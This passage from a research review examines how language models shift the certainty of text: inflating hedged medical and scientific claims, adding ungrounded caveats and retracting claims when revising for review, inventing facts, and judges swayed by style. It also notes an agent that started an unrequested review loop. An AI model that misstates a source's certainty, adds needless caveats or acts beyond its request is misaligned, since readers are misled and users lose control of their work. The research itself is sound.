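To check this judge, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a pool of 240. They agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore at least as reliable as one person.

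The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentence pairs with a known answer. It recognised 99 of 100 sentences that they had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those pairs may really have differed, since language models wrote them. Still, a distortion rate of around 13% could be mostly judge error, and the judge may err slightly towards rating rewrites as more certain.

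### How often the models changed a sentence's certainty

Most of the rates Belem and colleagues found are well above that level. The last two columns give the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
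| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano inflated certainty only in the X-ray sentences, and Llama lowered certainty in those sentences more often than it raised it.

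A hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose, so we would expect rewriting to inflate hedged text somewhat. To account for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. A general shift towards moderate certainty therefore doesn't fully explain the changes.

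News style caused the most distortion. In one paper, the studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude began its version with "Scientists have discovered". The same judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of the human-written news sentences paired with these findings, though this comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more information and different aims.

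Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only those that the judge rated as clear, the distortion rate for news style dropped to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. They also tried one of the older classifiers, which found fewer changes but mostly the same direction of change, except for Llama. On paraphrased X-ray sentences, the classifier found that Llama increased certainty in 11.8% of cases and decreased it in 1.2%, so Llama's apparent caution may depend on the judge.

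Shorter rewrites inflated certainty more, since shortening a sentence tends to remove hedges. But shortening explains only part of the effect. Among news-style rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

For longer texts, the results depend heavily on what researchers count. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 whole abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. In the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Nobody has checked the document-level judge against human ratings.

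*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) reports far heavier losses in medical documents. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised 1,200 clinical documents for a colleague or rewrote them for a patient. Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked expressions into definite statements. The gap is partly due to what each study counted. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only marked expressions, such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of", which they sorted into five levels. Their automatic labelling was 82% accurate in a manual check.

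### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own previous output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original sentence. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, decreases stayed roughly constant, but increases rose by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth round. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

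In one chain, the wording for tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) went from "could be" in the original report to "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in a still later one. Many readers would treat the first two phrases as equivalent, but the third turns a possibility into a diagnosis. In another chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that "are suggested by" the image, and then infiltration that "is evidenced by" it. A check that compares each version only with the previous one could pass every step of such a chain, so each version has to be compared with the original.

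The judge's ratings for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano show how the drift builds up. X-ray sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to end up more certain than the original. Scientific sentences mostly kept the rating they received early on.

Belem and colleagues suggest that medical text drifts for longer because it contains more hedges to weaken. They counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the X-ray text and 1.54 in the scientific findings, but they do not call this the cause. The explanation is weakened by their deliberate choice of many uncertain X-ray sentences, which raises the density. X-ray sentences are also shorter, at about 11 words in the source reports against 29 for the scientific findings, so both sets have roughly half a marker per sentence, and the distortion rate counts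 sentences. Differences in wording may matter more, though no experiment has tested this. Radiologists use a finely graded vocabulary for likelihood, so paraphrasing can strengthen a claim in many small steps, whereas a scientific "suggests" can become "shows" in a single step.

These paraphrase chains are harsher than many revision loops because each round started from the latest version alone, so a model could not restore a hedge that an earlier round had removed. In Self-Refine, the model sees all its earlier drafts and could in principle notice the loss. A loop that passes on only the newest draft has the same weakness as the chains.

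### Prompts, decoding settings and larger models

To reduce distortions of certainty, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged over the models, all three lowered the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, and only the third removed the bias towards increases.

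After that third instruction, about 19% of paraphrases were more certain than their source and about 21% were less certain. The errors cancel out on average, but that is little help to a reader who relies on one sentence. Du and colleagues likewise found that an explicit instruction to keep hedged statements hedged did not fully prevent the losses. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead tells the model how confident the rewrite should sound by supplying hedging words matched to a chosen level of confidence.

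When Belem and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable token, instead of sampling from among the likelier candidates as in the main experiments, distortion rose by 9% to 20%. Most of the extra changes were increases in certainty. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the inflated certainty, and the models often seem to assign the highest probability to the more assertive phrasing.

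Larger models still distorted certainty, but some lowered it more often than they raised it. In science news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted 74.8% of sentences and Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7%. GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. It made 31% of sentences less certain and 15.1% more certain. In X-ray paraphrases, the same model made 16.2% of sentences more certain and only about 3% less certain, so whether it mostly raised or lowered certainty depended on the task.

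### Polishing a paragraph for a journal

People often ask a model to make their writing stronger, which is a harder test than a neutral paraphrase. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested such a request in a preliminary benchmark for their manuscript-writing system. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 a suitably hedged paragraph, along with the data behind its numbers, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number, added promotional or comparative words such as "dramatically", or had fewer hedges than the original.

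All 45 revisions drifted when the prompt lacked the system's rules for tying text to evidence. When the prompt included those rules, 19 of GPT-4o mini's 30 revisions (63%) and 9 of GPT-5.2's 15 (60%) still drifted.

| Model | Rules | Promotional or comparative words added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
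| GPT-5.2 | No | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

GPT-5.2 hardly used promotional language, so a check for exaggerated adjectives would have passed most of its revisions. But without the rules, it removed more hedges per revision than GPT-4o mini (3.7 against 3.2). The rules cut hedge removal by 70% for GPT-4o mini and 80% for GPT-5.2. Drift rates fell by less because a revision counts as drifting if it loses even one hedge.

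The benchmark is small. Jha and colleagues wrote three artificial paragraphs and had two models from one company revise them repeatedly, so the 45 results are far from independent. They counted hedges from a word list, which can miss doubt that a model has reworded. They also asked for a more compelling text, which invites stronger claims, so the results are weak evidence about requests to fix only the grammar. It is unclear what instructions about hedging the models received. The prompt that Jha and colleagues published has rules on citations and on marking missing evidence, but none on hedges. If they used that prompt here, a direct instruction to keep every qualification might work better.

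### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Human editors do not always change hedging in the same direction. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts clinical notes from the audio of medical appointments. They used a list of 536 terms that express certainty or doubt to compare 62,811 note sections before and after clinicians at University of California Health edited them.

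Clinicians made edits affecting certainty in 6,568 sections. On balance, 3,440 of these sections (52%) became more uncertain and 2,516 (38%) more certain, while in the rest the edits cancelled out. When rewriting passages, clinicians added hedges where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed every hedge in 3,135. The most common substitution, made 71 times, replaced "likely" with "possibly". The pattern held for both companies whose software the clinicians used, but not for every specialty. Dermatologists moved furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists moved towards certainty.

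The method exaggerates this lean toward uncertainty. The word list has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so adding almost any text tends to make a note look less certain. The clinicians' rewritten passages were 43% longer than the drafts and contained 49% more listed terms, so the density hardly changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt. The substitutions are better evidence of added caution, since the opposite change, from "possibly" to "likely", was not among the ten most common and so occurred at most 19 times. The study shows that the clinicians did not inflate certainty on balance, but gives only modest support for the idea that they added caution.

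Even a clear difference would not prove that people handle uncertainty better than models. The clinicians had examined the patients and could see test results, so they based many of their edits on evidence that a paraphrasing model lacks. They made some edits for other reasons. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. A hedge added for that reason may be an ungrounded qualification.

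### Whether the original hedges were right

All these experiments judge rewrites against the source's wording. They show that models change how certain a text sounds without receiving new evidence, but none checks whether the claims were true. If the source was too hedged, a more assertive rewrite could be better calibrated. As *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out, confident language does not by itself show that a claim is overstated.

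The source's wording may itself be miscalibrated. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of the phrases radiologists use in their reports, accounting for the disease and the individual radiologist, and developed a method for working out which phrases to replace. In their hypothetical example, a writer should change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe" to reduce overconfidence. If a radiologist's "possibly" were too cautious, strengthening it a little would improve calibration, whereas changing an already overconfident "likely" to "is" would make it worse. Belem and colleagues would count both changes as inflation.

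A scientific paper may state its main result more strongly in one section than in another, so a rewrite has no single level of certainty to preserve. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weaker on average in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. A rewrite that strengthens a sentence from the discussion may therefore only match the paper's own abstract. Thelwall relied on one model's ratings and did not compare them with human judgments.

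Dropping a hedge might also be justified if the claim was well established in the rewriting model's training data. Belem and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim. The answers were almost unrelated to the changes in certainty (a rank correlation of about −0.1), so the models were apparently not correcting the text based on what they had learned in training.

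That result matters because changes in hedging that are unrelated to whether claims are true make it harder to tell true claims from false ones, even when the changes happen to improve average confidence. Suppose 50 of 100 hedged claims are true, as are 90 of 100 plain claims. If hedged and plain wording count as two levels of confidence, AUROC is 0.74. A paraphrase then removes the hedge from 40 claims at random, 20 of them true. Now 110 of 140 plain claims are true, so the accuracy of plain claims drops from 90% to 79%, and AUROC falls to 0.64.

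Removing hedges loses less information if they carried little to begin with. The figures in *CheXthought* (2026), a large dataset of written reasoning about chest X-rays, imply that about 42% of the confident descriptions agreed with the original X-ray report, against 37% of the hedged ones. The original report can be wrong too, so agreement does not measure accuracy. But if hedges in ordinary reports separate right from wrong this weakly, readers lose less when they are removed than the distortion rates suggest. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure calibration before and after the rewrite on sentences whose truth later became known, for example from a follow-up scan.

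## Revising research papers for an expected reviewer

Paraphrasing and polishing often make a text sound more certain, but asking a model to prepare a text for criticism can make it sound less certain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues found that recent GPT versions respond to such requests by adding caveats that were not in the original text, and that GPT-6 Astra sometimes withdraws the text's conclusions.

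The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped to write them. Each paragraph compares the work with earlier research, lists its contributions, analyses results or discusses what they mean. Twelve models revised every paragraph: eight GPT versions from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.7. The models saw only the paragraph and a phrase identifying its place in the paper. The standard request was to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review".

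A model might soften the authors' claims because the authors overstated them, or because it imagines a reviewer and adds whatever makes the text harder to attack. If it is correcting overstatement, it should leave well-supported claims alone, whereas if it is guarding against a reviewer, its caveats should depend on whether the request mentions one.

### Counting caveats and tracking claims

An ungrounded qualification is a caveat or doubt that nothing in the material given to the writer supports. To count them, Liao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash label every sentence without knowing who wrote it. Three kinds of sentence count:

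- a statement that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ...";
- a doubt that the source does not raise, such as an alternative explanation or a missing check;
- a vague limit, such as "in the evaluated settings", that names no particular setting.

A limitation that the source itself reports does not count. The main measure is the number of such sentences per 100 words:

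rate = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification ÷ total words)

The same model listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded what each revision did with them. A claim counts as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the revision described it as false, not shown, or true only in a narrower form.

The sentence labels are fairly reliable. When the researchers planted sentences of a known type in the original paragraphs, the labeller caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations. The retraction labels are less reliable. In a sample of 762 claims from 120 revisions, DeepSeek found 11 retractions, while two other models found 17 each and disagreed with DeepSeek about which claims had been retracted. All three models found the most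 retractions in GPT-6 Astra's revisions.

An ungrounded qualification can still be true. The writer saw only one paragraph of the paper, so a caveat counts as ungrounded even if the rest of the paper would have justified it.

### Polishing compared with revising for review

The table shows most of the models. The last two columns refer to revisions for peer review.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, polishing | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, revising for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
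|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
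| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original paragraphs have a rate of 0.04, so polishing added no caveats, but revising for review did, mainly in GPT versions from 5.5 on. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, an average 128-word paragraph has about 1.2 ungrounded qualifications, compared with 0.05 in the originals. About 70% of these qualifications state what the results do not show. GPT-6 Astra added at least one qualification to almost every paragraph that analysed results and retracted a claim in about 40% of those paragraphs.

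The researchers ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with high reasoning effort, which could partly explain the rise. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 added few qualifications at the same setting, so reasoning effort can't be the whole explanation.

Some revisions also discarded evidence. One paper originally cited studies that had found unsupported facts in 30–50% of summaries made by a certain method. GPT-6 Astra removed the figure and wrote only that earlier analyses had identified such summaries.

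Correcting authors' claims can't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's caution, because it also added caveats when it had no such claims to correct. For 16 of the papers, Liao and colleagues prepared a sheet of facts that covered the method and every reported result, including unfavourable ones, but left out the authors' interpretations. They asked the models to write paragraphs from it, without mentioning review. GPT-6 Astra's discussion paragraphs each had at least one ungrounded qualification and averaged 0.98 per 100 words, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5.5's.

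### Which requests trigger the caveats

To find out what the mention of review contributes, the researchers varied the request. Here are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the paper's chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
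| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

Asking the model to get the paper accepted led to fewer changes than asking it to make the paper withstand review, so high stakes alone had less effect than expected criticism. Requests that named a reviewer's concerns produced the most ungrounded qualifications, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some in response.

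Models also add qualifications when the request doesn't mention a reviewer. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra added 0.61 qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.77 when the researchers repeated the peer-review request at the same time. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the two requests had nearly the same effect. Most of the added caution therefore seems to come from being asked to check the claims, and an expected reviewer adds to it.

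Asking for claims to be stated "as strongly as the evidence warrants" seems the most natural choice for an author who wants calibrated wording. This instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's rate to 0.39, about half the rate under peer review, but the model still softened nearly a third of the claims. Nobody has checked whether it was right to soften them.

The polishing results provide little evidence about certainty inflation. The researchers had a label for claims that a revision strengthened, but they report no rates for it. In a separate test, the models shortened paragraphs by 7% to 9% on average when they polished them once, and in Belem and colleagues' experiments, shorter rewrites inflated certainty more. Polishing could therefore have removed some of the authors' hedges without changing any reported figure.

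### Three rounds of review and revision

In the requests above, the model had to imagine the reviewer. Liao and colleagues also ran a full critique-and-revise loop, in which the model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer, then revised the paragraph to address them. The instructions prohibited new experiments, results, analyses and citations. Each model went through three rounds, and the researchers compared every version with the paper's original paragraph.

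| Writer | Retracted, round 1 | Retracted, round 2 | Retracted, round 3 | Claims missing by round 3 | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, rounds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% | 27% | 0.95, 1.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 30% | 1.42, 1.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% | 30% | 1.87, 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 24% | 0.54, 0.70 |

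GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never retracted a claim in a single revision for peer review, but they retracted 11% and 18% of claims after one round of self-critique. In one revision, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". When the models only polished the text for three rounds, retractions stayed below 1%.

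The test itself partly causes the rise in caveats. A model told to address criticism without new evidence can do little besides qualify its claims, and the test counts doubts from the model's own review as ungrounded. The retractions are more informative, because Claude followed the same procedure and mostly avoided them. But each model responded to its own review, so the GPT versions may have retracted more because they wrote harsher reviews rather than because they gave in to criticism more readily. Having each model revise in response to the other's reviews would separate these explanations.

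By the third round, 30% of the original claims had disappeared from GPT-6 Astra's text, up from 8% after the first, so its lower retraction rate in later rounds is no sign that it restored the claims. The researchers read 12 of the claims that had disappeared from the four models' revisions. About a third had been replaced by a disclaimer, and about half were lost when the paragraph turned into definitions and statements of scope. Meanwhile, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. The fault in Claude's later revisions was that they added content that was not in the original, including citations to work published after the paper.

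### Keeping objections away from the writer

If seeing objections causes the problem, withholding them from the writer should help. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tested this outside academic writing. GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short drafts about business projects into reports of about 500 words, and a DeepSeek model counted the defensive statements GPT-6.1 Sol had added. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The expanded report added that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives, although nobody had suggested it would.

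| Method | Defensive statements added | Unsupported facts added | Draft claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the draft | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| Also told to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

Forbidding defensive writing removed most of the caveats, but the model then added 51 unsupported facts. Invented facts are worse for calibration than needless caveats, because they mislead readers rather than just taking up their time. In the third method, one copy of the model reviewed the draft, a second chose the objections that an ordinary reader would be likely to raise, and the writer saw only those. Chang had first tried giving the writer every objection with its probability and an instruction to ignore the unlikely ones, but an objection rated at 10% still ended up in the report.

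In a separate test, telling the writer that it need not consider doubts or claims absent from the draft worked about as well as separating the roles. This simpler fix reduced the defensive additions to one and kept 96% of the draft's claims. Separating the roles is therefore unnecessary if the only aim is to suppress caveats, but it is more useful when some criticism should get through. The writer may then also drop claims unrelated to the criticism. When each review point combined several issues, the writer kept only 40% of the claims that the review did not concern. Splitting the points into single issues raised this to 70%, and an instruction not to weaken unrelated claims raised it to 88%.

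Chang also reports that, in one case, a writing agent set up its own reviewer and asked it for weak points, although the user hadn't requested a review. So a critique-and-revise loop can start without the user's knowledge. All the counts in this study come from one model's judgment, and no person checked them.

### Checking the caution against the full papers

Whether a retraction is justified depends on the whole paper, which the revising models never saw. Liao and colleagues therefore had two PhD students compare the full papers with the revisions GPT-6 Astra made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students didn't know which model or request had produced the text. They judged all 46 claims that the automatic tracker had marked as retracted and 12 that the model had kept or softened.

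Both students found that the revision had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or chose other labels for the rest. What mattered most was how well the paper supported the claim:

- Both judged 20 of the changed claims overstated or contradicted by the paper, and all 20 changes warranted.
- They agreed that 15 of the changed claims were interpretations, which explain a result without being confirmed or refuted by it. Six of those changes were warranted and four unnecessary.
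- Both judged four of the changed claims supported, and all four changes unnecessary.

The students agreed that 18 of the changes were outright retractions. Of these, eight concerned overstated or contradicted claims, eight concerned interpretations, and none concerned a claim that both students found supported. They judged 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary.

One warranted retraction involved a paper on ALTI, a method for working out which parts of an input influence a language model. The paper explained a pattern in its results by saying that some datasets were simpler, which made the important words easier to find. GPT-6 Astra withdrew the explanation because the comparisons did not separate input length from other differences between the datasets. The full paper doesn't separate them either, so the original explanation was too confident.

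In a paper on plain-language summaries of research, GPT-6 Astra unnecessarily removed the claim that summaries from the journal eLife simplify more. It wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". That is true, but readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirm the original claim. A model that revises one paragraph at a time can easily make this mistake, and showing it the scores might have prevented it.

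The eLife sentence also reads much like a retraction, so the finding that no supported claim was retracted depends partly on how the students labelled such changes. The automatic tracker had found 46 retractions, but the students agreed on only 18. By their standard, GPT-6 Astra retracted about 4% of all claims under this request, rather than the 9.5% in the table. The figures for the three-round loops may need a similar reduction, though the students didn't check those revisions.

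The students rated the added qualifications much worse than the retractions. They examined 60 qualifications, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students judged 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. In another revision of the ALTI paragraph, for example, the model wrote that the results support the method's effectiveness on the metrics used, "rather than establishing the quality of its explanations more generally". The authors had claimed only that ALTI outperformed other methods in their tests.

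Both explanations for the models' caution therefore have some support. Most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions correct overstatements and probably improve calibration, while most of the added caveats address objections that a careful reader wouldn't raise. The evidence about retractions is weak because it comes from one model, one request and two annotators.

The researchers also tried to automate the check with a model that saw only the sheet of facts from each paper. Two other PhD students reviewed 40 of its verdicts. Both agreed with 9 of 12 "supported" verdicts, but they did not both agree with any of the 12 verdicts that a claim was overstated or contradicted. A revision loop that used this model to decide which claims to weaken would have had little basis for its decisions.

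### How AI reviewers and human readers respond

If a loop keeps the revisions that its critic scores highest, the critic's preferences shape the final text. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score two versions of each paragraph from 1 to 10, one that had only been polished and one that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The version that addressed concerns scored higher for all four writer models, by 1.29 points for GPT-5.5, 0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.22 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5.

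These versions differ in more than their caveats, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the defensive versions. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Both reviewers gave the trimmed versions lower scores for every writer. Some of the drop may come from the loss of text, since the drop grew from 0.41 points where trimming removed the fewest words to 1.24 where it removed the most.

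Reviewers complained of excessive caution about five times as often in GPT-6 Astra's defensive revisions as in its polished ones (0.26 complaints per review against 0.05). Yet even in reviews with this complaint, the GPT models' defensive revisions averaged scores of 6.50 to 6.79, compared with 5.72 to 5.81 for the polished revisions. Fewer complaints about overclaiming may explain part of the difference.

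The scoring instructions could also have encouraged this preference. They defined soundness as whether the claims match the evidence in the paragraph, and the reviewers saw nothing else of the paper, so narrowing a claim was a sensible way to score well. But the reviewers gave lower scores when the caveats were removed, even though the students had found most of the caveats they checked redundant.

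Four senior PhD students in computer science reacted differently when they read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, half polished and half defensive, without knowing how each was produced.

| Rating | Polished | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow (1–7) | 6.05 | 5.25 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra caveats did not prevent understanding. The AI reviewers, by contrast, rated the defensive versions clearer. The size of the difference is uncertain with only four readers, but the difference shows why an AI reviewer's clarity score is a poor substitute for asking readers.

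The fall of almost one point in perceived certainty matters most for calibration, but the study doesn't compare readers' impressions with the evidence for each claim, so it doesn't show how often the fall was justified.

### Whether judges now prefer hedged text

The AI reviewers' preference for caveats seems to contradict earlier work. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, then judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The added phrases should have made no difference, but the smaller Llama 3 model accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers when they were unhedged and only 47.8% when they expressed doubt. The larger Llama 3 model's rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

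Doubtful wording made the small judge reject more answers of every kind, so its accuracy on wrong answers also rose, from 46.8% to 87.2%. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and showed no such bias. In the study's comparisons of two models, adding doubt to the stronger model's answers made the judges switch to the weaker model's in more than 30% of cases.

Two 2026 studies of AI peer review are evidence against the idea that newer judges have learned to value caution. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the key claims of 100 conference papers in cautious, neutral and bold language. On a 10-point scale, the cautious versions scored 0.52 points lower than the original papers when Gemini 2.5 reviewed them and 0.26 lower when GPT-5.1 did. Neutral wording made no significant difference, while bold wording lowered scores by 0.10 points with Gemini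 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT-5.1.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 was told to rewrite each paper in a confident and an unconfident style without changing the scientific content, and six models reviewed both versions. All six preferred the confident version more often than the unconfident one, by a ratio that ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer, 21.0% of the papers would have been accepted only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the unconfident one. GPT-5.5 was less sensitive to style and gave both versions the same score in 72% of cases.

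When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell significantly with all three reviewers they tested this on. Removing words that emphasise certainty lowered scores less, and the effect was significant with only one reviewer. The unconfident versions scored lower than the original papers with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two.

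These results are compatible with those of Liao and colleagues, because the two groups changed the text in different ways. The unconfident papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and their frequent use of words such as "appears" and "tend" makes the findings themselves sound weak. A defensive revision can state the main result plainly and add a sentence about what it does not establish, which looks more like rigour. The reviewers' tasks also differed. Those who penalised hedging read whole papers, while those who rewarded caveats read single paragraphs and had instructions to match each claim to the evidence shown there.

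The preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the type of caution, rather than having reversed since 2024. Differences between the reviewing models may also contribute, since only the study that found a reward for caveats used Claude Sonnet 5. Having the same models score both kinds of edit on the same paragraphs would settle the question. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for distinguishing between types of caution, since its AI reviewers responded well both to removing self-deprecating remarks and to acknowledging limitations.

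Revising a paper to improve an AI reviewer's score risks making its claims more or less tentative without any change in the evidence. A reviewer that dislikes tentative language rewards removing warranted hedges, while one that looks for explicit limits rewards adding redundant caveats. Peer reviews seem to have little effect on how models judge a paper's claims. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), models rated how overstated scientific claims were from 0 to 1, and seeing peer reviews raised their ratings by an average of only 0.028.

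Judges also miss many of the small changes that matter for calibration. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made one small edit to each claim. Three people had confirmed which edits made a claim too strong. Removing a hedge changed the judges' verdicts in only 21% of cases. Strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "most", changed them in 44.5%. Harmless edits to style, order or formatting changed them in about 5.5%.

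All seven judges noticed edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made one firmer (38.3% against 26.2% overall). Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and even the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. Stronger critics may do better, but a loop that used one of these seven would probably miss most single deleted hedges. It would be more likely to catch a revision that extended a finding from one group of patients to all patients than one that changed "may help" to "helps".

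## A manager agent that sends reports back

Many systems that divide a task among several language models put one in charge. This manager agent reads the others' work and can send it back for revision, on the assumption that a second attempt will be better. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this assumption with business reports about laptops. When the manager sent a report back, the writer kept most of the text and added hedges.

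### The two teams

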